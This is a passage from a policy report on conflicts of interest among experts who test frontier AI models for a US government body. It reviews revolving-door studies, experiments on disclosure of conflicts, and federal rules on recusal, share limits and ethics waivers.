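- In years of weak private-sector job growth, the extra leniency towards future employers averaged 7.4 percentage points. In years of strong growth it averaged 16.
- Examiners who left had granted more patents to firms near their old college, an area where they were more likely to look for work. Examiners who stayed showed no such preference, so local loyalty is an unlikely explanation.

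The extra patents were also worse. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common but imperfect measure of quality. They were broader too. Examination normally narrows a patent by adding about 65 words to its shortest independent claim, but it added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words when the applicant was the examiner's future employer.

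This is strong evidence because the different checks support the same conclusion. Its main weakness here is that most of these examiners were junior staff making routine decisions alone. A frontier model test usually involves a team, and a colleague may notice if one member gives up on an attack too early. Tabakovic and Wollmann also stress that they chose the patent office for its rich data, and that favouritism may not be the office's most pressing problem.

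Credit rating agencies are private, but their analysts also judge firms that may hire them. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared analysts' ratings with those of benchmark rating agencies. Analysts inflated their ratings of future employers before changing jobs, but not their ratings of other firms. The effect was modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann. They doubt that findings about analysts apply directly to officials, whose work faces no market discipline.

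Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found both favours and displays of skill among the same analysts. She studied 245 analysts at Moody's who issued 24,406 ratings of securitised products (bundles of loans sold as securities) from 2000 to 2009. She measured accuracy by how far a separate team at Moody's later had to correct each rating. An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than average was 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank that sold such products. The prospect of a job also seems to have made analysts more accurate, by 38% to 44% for each one-standard-deviation rise in the likelihood of a bank hiring them.

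But optimism about a particular bank's deal made an analyst more likely to get a job at that bank, even though optimism in general did not help. Kempf's study also compares analysts only with their colleagues, so it would not show a bias they all shared. If the whole agency was too generous before the financial crisis, an analyst could be more accurate than most and still be wrong.

### Lawyers and bank supervisors

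SEC trial lawyers who later left seem to have been tougher than those who stayed. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over misleading company accounts from 1990 to 2007. About 31% of them left for private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the lawyers charged the company's chief executive.

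Lawyers who left for private practice had won higher damages on average, but their cases were no more or less likely to involve criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The pattern was clearer among those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined the median firm by this measure of specialisation, those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile had won 28% higher damages. Their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

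There were also some signs of favours. On a few outcomes, enforcement was weaker by lawyers based in Washington, who had more access to senior SEC officials, and by those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. Contacts may matter more than courtroom skill in those jobs.

The study's biggest gap is that it covers only cases the SEC chose to bring. A lawyer who wanted to help a company could do far more by dropping an investigation than by seeking lower damages, and the SEC does not publish data on investigations that end without charges. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this by examining cases with heavy press coverage, which would have been hard to drop. If lawyers were helping companies by dropping cases, they might have been lenient in these cases instead, but the study found no sign of this. The result is reassuring but indirect evidence. Michael Smallberg of the Project On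 Government Oversight told The New York Times that he did not dispute the findings, but doubted that "a single study could possibly track all the ways" the revolving door might matter.

AI testing has the same gap. A tester can help a developer by not testing for a particular danger, and outsiders would have nothing to compare in the final report.

The results for patent examiners and SEC lawyers conflict less than they seem to, because the SEC study mainly shows how hard lawyers fought in general, while the patent study shows how examiners treated the firms that later hired them. Someone can earn a reputation for toughness across a hundred cases and still be gentle in the one that involves a future employer, and Kempf found almost exactly this pattern at Moody's.

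The evidence on bank supervisors mostly supports the skill hypothesis, but it is less direct. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used the online CVs of current and former regulators, more than 35,000 of them according to Cochrane (2014). They found that more people moved both into and out of regulation when enforcement was intense. If banks had been rewarding leniency, one would expect more departures when enforcement was weak. However, banks may need more help with the rules during a crackdown, so they might recruit former regulators then even if some had done them favours.

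*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that financial firms became safer after hiring former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after the hire, the part of share price volatility specific to the firm fell by about 7.5% of its average, and the firms also reduced their borrowing. The study found little sign that regulators had been less active or imposed lower fines in the two years before or after the hire. Shive and Forster could see only public enforcement, so their data would not show an inquiry that was stopped privately. They therefore concluded only that any regulators trading favours for jobs were not doing so flagrantly.

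### Loyalty to a past employer

A former employer can affect an official's judgement even when no job or money is at stake. Kubic, Silva and Toynbee studied accountants at the SEC who review companies' financial statements, many of whom used to work for large audit firms. Reviewers who came from Deloitte, KPMG, EY or PwC are less likely to detect an error in a company's accounts when their former firm audited them, according to *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, the McCombs School of Business' summary of the 2026 paper.

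This is perhaps the closest parallel to AI testing, because the bias leads reviewers to miss problems. The reviewers' tie is also weak, since the SEC is reviewing the company, not its auditor. A former OpenAI engineer who tests an OpenAI model has a more direct tie to the work under review. However, reviewers may miss these errors because they share the auditor's habits, rather than out of loyalty. Someone who learned accounting at Deloitte, for example, may find a Deloitte-style treatment normal. If so, the remedy in AI testing would be to pair the engineer with someone trained elsewhere.

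The bias fades as reviewers gain several years of experience at the SEC. This supports hiring permanent staff over short postings. It also suggests that the one-year limit in the American impartiality rule may be too short. That rule would not normally cover such an indirect tie.

deHaan and colleagues found no such effect when they looked at lawyers who had joined the SEC from private firms. Their cases ended much like everyone else's. But this part of the study was small, with 195 pairings of a lawyer and a case, and it asked whether these lawyers were softer in general. Kubic and colleagues asked whether reviewers were softer on work connected to one former employer, which is where loyalty is more likely to appear.

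A shared outlook may also affect judgement, though not always in the industry's favour. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, every participant from a frontier company reported regular internal discussions about AI systems improving themselves. Academics had often given the idea little thought, and one said that scepticism was "like a cultural thing in academia". An official from a frontier company might therefore take the risks of self-improving AI more seriously than one from a university. The interviews don't show which group is right, but they are a reason not to assume that people from industry will play down every risk.

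### Votes on drug advisory committees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether to approve drugs, and many of these experts have financial ties to drug companies. These committees provide the closest large body of evidence on advisers with a current stake, as opposed to officials who hope for an industry job later.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 FDA committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings. The FDA made members withdraw in only about 1% of cases. To test whether conflicts affected votes, the researchers compared members with and without ties at each of 76 meetings that held a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug.

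| Member's tie | Likelihood of voting for the drug, compared with members without that kind of tie | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any relevant company | 1.10 times | 1.03 to 1.17 |
| A competitor of the drug's maker | 1.20 times | 1.12 to 1.28 |
| The drug's maker | 0.74 times | 0.39 to 1.39 |

These results are odd if members were voting for their own financial interests. Those with ties to a competitor were more likely to support the drug, while those with ties to its maker were, if anything, less likely. *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?* (Golec and Vernon, 2009), which the FDA funded, reports that the agency used these results to argue that members with ties had tended to vote against their own interests.

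Lurie and colleagues offered other explanations. They could use only 11 meetings to study ties to the drug's maker, so that estimate is very uncertain. The FDA may also have screened out the worst conflicts of that kind. Or a tie to any drug company may reflect a generally friendly attitude to the industry. If the last explanation is right, making members sell their shares would not change how they vote.

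Removing every member with a conflict would not have reversed the result of any of the 76 votes, though it would usually have reduced the drug's support. But such members can decide a close vote. At a 2005 meeting outside the study's sample, an FDA committee voted on three painkillers. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the members who had ties, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three.

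Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) is a later and much larger study, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members from 1997 to 2011. It separates ties to one company from ties to several. Members whose only financial interest was in the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. Members who also had interests in competitors showed no significant difference. Members who sat on an advisory board for the drug's maker, and for no other affected company, showed the largest effect, with odds 4.97 times those of members with no ties.

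Odds can be misleading, so suppose that a member with no ties has a 50% chance of supporting a drug. The first result would raise that chance to about 60%, and the advisory board result would raise it to about 83%.

Pham-Kanter's study can't show that the money changed anyone's mind, because a company may invite experts onto its advisory board who already believe in its drug. The distinction matters less when a government is choosing advisers, since the committee's advice would lean towards the company in either case. It matters more when choosing a remedy, because ending the payments would help if they caused the bias but would do little if the company had picked experts who already favoured its drug.

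Committee members can also have indirect ties to industry, through organizations it funds. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, at least one member who was supposed to speak for the public was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. Nobody has yet shown whether this changed their votes, so the figure is a reason to check the funding of nonprofit AI experts but not evidence that their advice is biased.

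### Do experts with ties judge better?

Supporters of hiring from industry could reply that biased experts are still better than ignorant ones, and some evidence supports them. Excluding patents for future and prospective employers, the patents granted by examiners who later left for law firms received 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues. The more accurate analysts at Moody's were also the ones banks wanted. An agency that refused to hire anyone attractive to industry would probably lose some of its best people.

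But these studies are about people who might join a company later. They don't show that owning shares or taking a company's fees makes anyone a better judge while they hold office. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes the closest test of this in the FDA research, a study by Golec and Cooper. They compared FDA advisory committees' votes with investors' expectations, on the theory that a biased committee would surprise investors by approving weak drugs. Committees with conflicted members made up most of the sample but produced only 42% of the approvals that surprised investors.

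Golec and Cooper also compared approval rates. Committees with conflicted members approved 70.0% of drugs, and the FDA went on to approve 75.2% of the drugs those committees had considered. For committees without conflicts, the figures were 69.1% and 71.1%. These figures do not suggest that committees with conflicts were either reckless or more accurate.

The test has serious limits. Investors who knew about the members' ties might have expected a biased vote and not been surprised by it. Gaffney adds that the study did not check whether the FDA and its committees agreed on individual drugs, or whether approved drugs later proved unsafe.

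Excluding experts can leave a committee short of knowledge. In 2005 an FDA panel weighed the heart risks of a diabetes drug without a cardiologist, partly because the panel's only one had a conflict. But this usually seems avoidable. Seven of the 16 committees that Lurie and colleagues studied kept conflicts to at most 20% of appearances. The FDA's gastrointestinal committee kept working as the share of votes by members with a conflict fell from 32% in 1996–2000 to about 10% in 2016–2020, according to *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee meetings*.

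*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many frontier AI experts hold equity in frontier companies, so excluding people with industry ties would probably rule out more of the available expertise in AI than it does at the FDA.

### The most dangerous ties for AI

The worst tie for a tester is probably an exclusive one to the company whose model is being tested. An engineer who consults only for OpenAI, or who hopes to join it next year, seems more likely to go easy on an OpenAI model than one who could work for any of its competitors. A recent job at the company is also a concern, mainly because the engineer may miss certain problems. CAISI could reduce both risks by choosing testers for each model separately and having a second team repeat part of each test, much as Moody's used a separate team to correct its ratings.

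Pham-Kanter's finding that ties to several companies cancel out is not reassuring when officials write rules, because a rule that requires testing before release would burden OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together. An official with a stake in all three would have no reason to favour one of them but a strong reason to prefer a weak rule. An official who hoped to work for any one of them would also have reason to prefer a weak rule. Under the skill hypothesis, an official who plans to sell their knowledge of the rules may also gain from making them complicated.

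There is very little direct evidence on whether officials with industry ties write rules differently. Golec and Vernon found that FDA committee meetings on general topics in 2006 had no measurable effect on drug companies' share prices, which suggests that advisers who owned shares had little to gain from those meetings. But the topics were often technical, such as how to measure the potency of gene therapies, and a testing rule aimed at half a dozen AI developers could affect their value much more. The McCombs summary also cites a 2021 New York Times report on former tax lawyers from the large accounting firms who joined the Treasury Department, drafted rules that benefited their old firms' clients, and then returned to those firms with promotions. These examples don't establish how often this happens.

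We can be fairly confident that some officials favour a likely future employer when they have a lot of discretion and little supervision. The chance of an industry job probably also makes many officials work harder. We can only guess how large either effect would be in AI. The evidence on shares is weaker, because the drug committee studies don't separate them from consulting fees, grants and other payments. Yet American law is strictest about shares and much more lenient about hopes of a future job, for which the evidence of bias is better.

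## Does disclosing a conflict protect the public?

Disclosure is the mildest remedy for a conflict of interest, because the official keeps both the job and the shares. It could protect the public by warning people to treat the official's advice with caution, by letting an ethics officer step in, or by prompting officials to give up ties they would rather not admit to. Experiments suggest that warnings often fail, but that people can behave better when they want to avoid having something embarrassing to disclose.

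### What officials must disclose

Executive branch officials report their finances to their own agency on one of two forms. Senior officials file Form 278e, which the public can obtain. Less senior officials whose work could create a conflict file Form 450, which is confidential. Agencies have no discretion to release it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Policies of confidential financial disclosure reporting* (2023).

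| | Form 278e | Form 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Senior officials, including senior special government employees (SGEs), who serve more than 60 days in a year | Other SGEs who help make policy or sit on advisory committees, and less senior staff with real discretion over contracts, grants or regulation |
| Who can read it | Anyone who asks | The agency and its ethics officers |
| Value of assets | Yes, in ranges | No |
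| Updates | Yearly, plus separate reports of trades | Yearly for regular staff; SGEs file again only when reappointed |

An agency can exempt officials from filing disclosures if their duties make a conflict unlikely. A rule reproduced by FindLaw, a legal reference site, gives the example of a grants analyst whose superiors review every recommendation. That analyst need not file unless the agency decides otherwise. A junior engineer who designs tests at CAISSI might be exempt for the same reason.

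The rules for people on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) are looser still. The Office of Government Ethics' *Application of the Financial Disclosure Requirements to Detailees* (2002) explains that detailees in senior posts must file public reports, while agencies "may require" confidential reports from the rest. So a METR researcher on detail to CAISI would probably have to file a report only if CAISI required one.

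Anyone can request a copy of a section 208 waiver, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public availability of agency waivers* allows the agency to black out anything exempt under freedom of information law and requires it to withhold some other details.

### What outsiders can learn

Public disclosure reports are useful, but somebody has to collect them. ProPublica journalists spent more than a year gathering nearly 3,200 records on more than 1,500 of President Trump's appointees for *Documents Reveal a Web of Financial Ties* (Johnson, Roberts and Shaw, 2026). The records show, for example, that Todd Blanche of the Justice Department owned at least $159,000 in crypto assets when he shut down investigations into crypto companies. They also show that Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, could keep buying tax, accounting and health care services from the investment firm he said he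 had divested from.

Even public disclosure reports leave gaps. At least a dozen officials declined to name former clients. Because officials report asset values in ranges, ProPublica's *Explore Financial Disclosures From President Trump and 2,300 of His Appointees* can only place the total assets of the officials it covers between $30 billion and $74 billion. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2023) also asked for the form to show each official's type of appointment. Without that, a reader who sees a company salary on the form may not know whether the official was allowed to take it.

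The public learns far less about a typical part-time adviser. An OpenAI engineer who worked at CAISSI one day a week would serve about 52 days a year, so their financial disclosure report would be confidential whatever their rank or pay. The public could request a copy of any waiver but, as with David Sacks, could not see the holdings behind it. The same problem can arise with much more powerful part-timers. In May 2025, House Oversight Democrats (2025) complained to the White House that it had not made Elon Musk's disclosures public.

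### Disclosure can make advice worse

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on disclosure, in which 147 students played a game with six jars of coins. Some were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for guessing its value accurately. The others were advisers, who could examine the jar closely, knew that every jar held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to each estimator.

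Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, so the two had the same interest. The other advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Half of these conflicts stayed hidden, while a bold note under the adviser's suggestion disclosed the rest. The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Cain, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a dissertation that shares the paper's title, gives these averages:

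| | Same interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

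Disclosure roughly doubled the amount by which advisers exaggerated. Estimators who saw the warning discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4. Their average guess happened to be almost exactly right, but individual guesses were more scattered and so further from the truth. Estimators, whom disclosure was meant to protect, earned less and advisers earned more, although both differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

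Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. They may have felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned, or they may have expected the estimator to mark the advice down and raised it to compensate.

Estimators probably discounted too little because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students learned that the figure came from someone who wanted them to guess too high or too low. These warnings made no significant difference to their estimates.

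The coin experiment was small, with only 21 to 24 advisers in each group. Students also tended to undervalue the jars, so exaggerated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. A follow-up with 261 people addressed the second problem by using the sale prices of four local houses, which participants could judge better. It also kept the same pairs together for four rounds, so that advisers had a reputation to lose. The houses sold for an average of about $190,000. The average suggestion was $236,137 from advisers with a hidden conflict and $255,394 from those who had to write out a disclosure by hand. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, but disclosure affected each side's earnings much as it had in the coin experiment.

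### Listeners feel they have to comply

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 people in Pittsburgh to choose between two dice lotteries with small prizes, or to advise someone else on the choice. Nearly everyone preferred lottery A when choosing without an adviser. But advisers with a conflict got a prize of their own only if the other person chose lottery B.

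The share of choosers who took the worse lottery was 42% when advisers kept quiet about this conflict and 76% when they disclosed it. Disclosure made choosers trust biased advice less, but it also made them more uncomfortable about rejecting it in front of an adviser who would lose a prize. When Sah and colleagues repeated the experiment with better prizes, the share taking the worse lottery rose from 30% without disclosure to 75% with it.

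A written note from the organisers put less pressure on choosers than a personal disclosure from the adviser. After the note, 53% took the worse lottery, compared with 75% after the adviser's disclosure. People also felt less pressure when they could decide in private or change their minds later. A later paper, *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018), found that people also worry that rejecting advice after a disclosure will look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty.

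A minister is less likely than a member of the public to give up something valuable out of politeness. But the director of a small testing centre may well hesitate to overrule a colleague who has just admitted to owning shares in an AI company, particularly if nobody else in the office understands the AI model being tested.

The lottery experiments do not clearly confirm that disclosure makes advisers give worse advice. In the first experiment, 88% of advisers who disclosed a conflict recommended the worse lottery, compared with 77% of those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, most advisers gave bad advice even without disclosure, and they could not exaggerate their advice when choosing between two lotteries as they could with a price.

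### Experiments in which disclosure helped

Other studies have found that disclosure can reduce bias, and Cain and Banker (2020) review three of them in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners learned how good the advice had been and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found that it did so when listeners could punish bad advisers. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers thought their profession put clients first, but increased it where they thought self-interest was normal.

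Cain and Banker doubt that these results apply outside the laboratory, because the experiments made it unusually clear when an adviser was lying. For example, some advisers knew a narrow range that contained the right answer and gave a figure outside it. A biased doctor usually believes their own advice, and nobody can prove otherwise. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the argument fits AI testing well. A tester who stops attacking a model's safeguards after six hours can say that six hours seemed enough. If a second team repeated part of the test, the tester would have a reason to be careful, much like the advisers in Koch and Schmidt's experiment.

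Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a newer version of the coin-jar game and found that concern for reputation reduced bias, but not when disclosure was compulsory. They suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition protects a government less in AI, because it cannot easily replace a scarce expert whose advice turns out to be poor.

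### Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict

In all the experiments where disclosure backfired, advisers could not avoid their conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what happens when advisers can avoid it. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised could see only a small corner of it. When advisers had no choice about the conflict, disclosure again made their advice worse. It was 92 dots too high on average with disclosure and 29 without.

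Sah and Loewenstein then let a new group of advisers choose how they would be paid. One option paid $5 if the person they advised made an accurate estimate. The other created a conflict of interest by paying $10 if the estimate was at least 100 dots too high. When nobody would find out, 63% chose the conflict of interest. When they would have to disclose it, only 33% did. The people they advised were right 35% of the time with disclosure and 14% without it.

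A larger experiment with 248 university alumni gave a similar result. The share who accepted the conflict fell from 39% to 16% when disclosure was compulsory, and to 24% when it was voluntary. Every adviser in the voluntary group who turned the conflict down chose to say so. Advisers who accepted the conflict gave advice that was roughly 140 dots too high in every group. Disclosure therefore helped by reducing the number of conflicted advisers, but it did not improve the advice of those who remained.

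This evidence is limited because the advisers were giving up only a few dollars, while an engineer might have to give up $400,000 in unvested stock. Sah and Loewenstein argue that the deterrent effect of disclosure grows with the temptation, because a bigger conflict is more embarrassing to reveal. That may be true of a paid holiday from a drug company, but it seems less likely for AI company stock, which almost everyone in the field regards as normal pay.

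### Published payments to doctors

Field evidence comes mainly from American laws that make drug companies publish what they pay doctors. The results are mixed, according to Deck and Tracy, who summarise several studies:

- After Massachusetts passed a disclosure law, doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. Prescriptions fell for cheap generic versions as well as branded ones, so the law may have made doctors more cautious in general rather than less biased towards the companies that paid them.
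- The federal disclosure law had little effect on the average payment. Companies instead paid more money to fewer doctors.
- In states that required public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

Sah and Loewenstein cite a more encouraging case, in which drug companies' spending on marketing in the District of Columbia, including gifts to doctors, fell between 2007 and 2010 under a disclosure rule. But this decline in one city does not show that the rule was the cause, and it is unclear whether doctors or companies changed their behaviour.

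In the states, disclosure seems to have discouraged doctors with little to lose from having industry ties, but left the largest ties in place. If AI experts behaved the same way, a disclosure rule might lead an academic to drop a small consulting contract with Google but have no effect on an employee with millions of dollars in stock.

### Asking before the appointment

Special government employees (SGEs) who must file Form 450 normally have 30 days after they start to do so. By then, a full-time SGE could have used about 21 of their 130 working days. Candidates can also file while the agency is considering them, so CAISI could ask for the report before making an offer.

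The experiments support asking about conflicts before appointment, as the British civil service does, because a candidate can still sell shares or end a consulting contract, and the agency can still choose somebody else. After the appointment, both sides have a reason to tolerate the conflict. Early disclosure would not reduce the money an expert loses by giving up unvested stock, but the agency could at least plan the expert's work around that conflict.

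### Telling someone who can act

Even public disclosure is mainly meant to help agencies find conflicts, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Public Financial Disclosure*. An ethics officer can keep an official with a conflict away from the matter, and so doesn't have to guess how far the conflict has distorted the official's advice, as the students had to with the coin jars. None of these experiments tested an ethics officer, so the case for one rests on reasoning and on the finding that notes from a third party put less pressure on listeners. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) also recommends involving a third party and giving people time to think.

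At CAISSI, the ethics office could tell the director in writing about a tester's shares well before the director and the tester discuss a result. The director could then decide what to do without the tester present, instead of hearing about the shares from the tester in person.

Publishing disclosures as well would help when the ethics officer is weak or answers to the person with the conflict. But a sound test result could then lose credibility because the tester owned a few shares. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports a "disclosure penalty" in six experiments on advisers whose advice was good. It therefore makes sense to publish the finances of officials who shape policy or approve results, and to keep most junior engineers' reports confidential, as the SEER Act would.

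### What the form should ask

Form 450 lists a filer's investments but not their value, so $20,000 and $20 million of Anthropic stock look the same. To tell whether a holding is small enough to be exempt, an ethics officer would have to ask for the amount separately. Agencies can add questions to the form if the Office of Government Ethics agrees. None of the experiments compared disclosing amounts with disclosing names alone, but the evidence on payments to doctors suggests that people with large and small ties may respond differently to disclosure.

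Both forms cover continuing arrangements with employers, which should reveal stock that vests while an employee is on leave, but they don't cover who funds the employer. A fellow or a borrowed academic could therefore complete the form honestly without mentioning that most of their salary came from a donor with a stake in an AI company. The lending organisation knows its donors better than the expert does, so the agency should ask the organisation directly.

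The duty to report job negotiations in writing covers only officials who file public reports, so it misses most part-time advisers and most people who test models. Extending it to them would add little burden and would give them a reason to put off job talks with a company until they had finished testing its model. Disclosure works best for conflicts that people can avoid, such as negotiating with a company while testing its model.

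A special government employee who files a disclosure in January and buys Nvidia shares in February may not have to report them until reappointment. A yearly form would also be too slow for an engineer who tests a different company's model every few weeks. Before each test, CAISI could ask testers whether they own shares in the developer, have recently worked for it or hope to get a job there. A tester who answered yes could move to another model before the work began.

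## When recusal, divestiture and waivers work

Moving a tester to another model is a form of recusal. The agency loses little when the tester has one small conflict and there is plenty of other work to do, but people from frontier companies often have larger conflicts. Suppose an engineer is on unpaid leave from Anthropic to work full-time at CAISSI, and owns $2 million of Anthropic stock. The director wants help with four tasks: testing Anthropic's newest model, testing OpenAI's newest model, drafting testing standards for all frontier developers, and buying office software.

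Under section 208, the engineer has one conflict from the stock and another from the job at Anthropic, which they keep while on leave. Selling the stock would remove only the first.

### Small holdings

Officials can ignore some holdings altogether. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* sets these limits on the combined holdings of an official, their spouse and their minor children:

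| Holding | Kind of matter | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Listed shares in a company that is a party | Specific parties, such as a test of that company's model | $15,000 in total |
| Listed shares in companies that are affected but are not parties | Specific parties, such as a test of a rival's model | $25,000 in total, including any shares in the parties |
| Listed shares in companies that a general rule affects | General applicability, such as a testing standard | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all |
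| Funds that concentrate on the affected industry | Either kind | $50,000 in total |
| Diversified mutual funds | Either kind | None |

These limits appear to be current. An example in the Code of Federal Regulations still used the $15,000 figure in February 2026, and the Office of Government Ethics' *Public Participation Opportunities*, which tracks changes to the ethics rules, lists no changes to the exemptions. In 2024 the office issued guidance on when "thematic" funds count as industry funds, and a fund that buys only AI companies probably would.

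The engineer's $2 million is 133 times the lowest limit. Even a small holding can rise above or fall below the limit as prices change. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $88.30 two days later, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). An official with 150 shares would have held $16,725 of stock on Wednesday morning, too much to be allowed to test an Anthropic model, and $13,245 at Friday's close, which the exemption allows. The regulations suggest a standing order with a broker to sell whatever exceeds the limit.

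These exemptions cover shares but not jobs, so they would not help the engineer while on leave, even if the holding were tiny. A separate exemption lets a professor on leave work on a general rule that affects their university only as one of many, but company employees on leave have no equivalent. The difference makes sense for frontier AI, where a general rule may affect only half a dozen developers. The professor's exemption would not apply either if only two or three universities stood to benefit.

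### One engineer, four tasks

The table shows what the engineer could do under each remedy.

| Task | Keep the stock and the job, and recuse | Sell the stock but stay on leave | Sell the stock and resign from Anthropic | Get a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test Anthropic's model | No | No | Section 208 allows it, but the impartiality rule normally prevents it for a year | Possible, but hard to justify |
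| Test OpenAI's model | Only if the result would not directly and predictably affect Anthropic | The same | Yes | Possible, and easier to justify |
| Draft standards for all frontier developers | No | No | Yes, at once | Possible |
| Buy office software | Yes, unless Anthropic is a bidder or supplier | The same | Yes, with the same exception for the first year | Not normally needed |

The OpenAI test is the hardest to classify. In an example from the regulations, a drug committee member owns $20,000 of stock in Mega Drug, which sells the only lung cancer drug of its kind, and the committee is reviewing another company's competing drug. The member may take part because the holding is under the $25,000 limit for companies that are not parties. This implies that a decision about one company can directly affect its rival's shareholders, in which case the engineer's $2 million would be far over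 the limit.

However, drug approval determines whether a competitor may sell its product, while a CAISI test does not by itself stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), an effect is not "direct" if it depends on speculative later events. An ethics officer could reasonably decide either way on whether a test's effect is direct.

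That decision determines how much of the job the engineer could still do after recusal. If CAISSI tested models from six developers equally often, the engineer could do five sixths of the testing when rivals' tests created no conflict, and none of it when they did. In the second case, the engineer would be left with buying the office software, which doesn't require frontier AI expertise, and perhaps basic research on testing methods, if it was too general to count as a particular matter.

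Selling the stock while staying on leave achieves little. The engineer would no longer have a personal stake in Anthropic's share price, but section 208 would still bar the same tasks because the engineer would still be an Anthropic employee. The engineer would also receive more stock as it vested during the leave, which the Justice Department's opinion on section 209 allows. Resigning would free the engineer to do almost everything except deal with Anthropic itself, but they would lose any unvested stock.

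### The two waiver tests

Section 208 contains two tests for an ethics waiver. For most officials, including a full-time tester, the agency must find under section 208(b)(1) that their financial interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of their work. Special government employees (SGEs) on advisory committees covered by the Federal Advisory Committee Act can also get a waiver under section 208(b)(3) if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

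| | Section 208(b)(1) | Section 208(b)(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Any official | SGEs on, or under consideration for, advisory committees |
| What the agency must find | The interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's work | The need for the person outweighs the conflict |
| How scarce expertise counts | Need is one of several extra factors | The uniqueness of the person's qualifications and the difficulty of replacing them both count |

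Under either test, the official responsible for the appointment should issue the waiver in writing before the work begins, consult the Office of Government Ethics when practicable, and send the office a copy. The person's good character is not a reason to grant a section 208(b)(1) waiver.

The engineer would struggle to pass the first test. If an Anthropic model failed and the share price fell by 5%, the engineer would lose $100,000, about half the top General Schedule salary. The agency may also consider the holding's share of the person's total assets. If the engineer's assets totaled $2.5 million, the stock would make up 80% of them. A billionaire with a $20 million stake would have ten times as much to lose, but the stake might be only 1% of their wealth. David Sacks's crypto waiver relied on this kind of comparison. The regulations also list the dollar value as a factor, so an agency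 can refuse a waiver for a large stake even if it is a small part of the person's wealth.

An agency could make the engineer's waiver easier to defend by narrowing the job. For example, the engineer might advise on the design of a test that applies to every developer, while colleagues run it on Anthropic's models and someone else approves the result. The agency would use much of what the engineer knows, and the engineer would have little power to help Anthropic.

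The scarcity of AI experts is a much stronger argument under the second, more lenient test. If the engineer joined an advisory committee instead, the agency could point out that few people without stock know how to attack a model's safeguards. The second test is reasonable for someone who only gives advice, but applying it to the person who evaluates the model would be risky, because nearly every good candidate in frontier AI is hard to replace.

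### Tax relief on a forced sale

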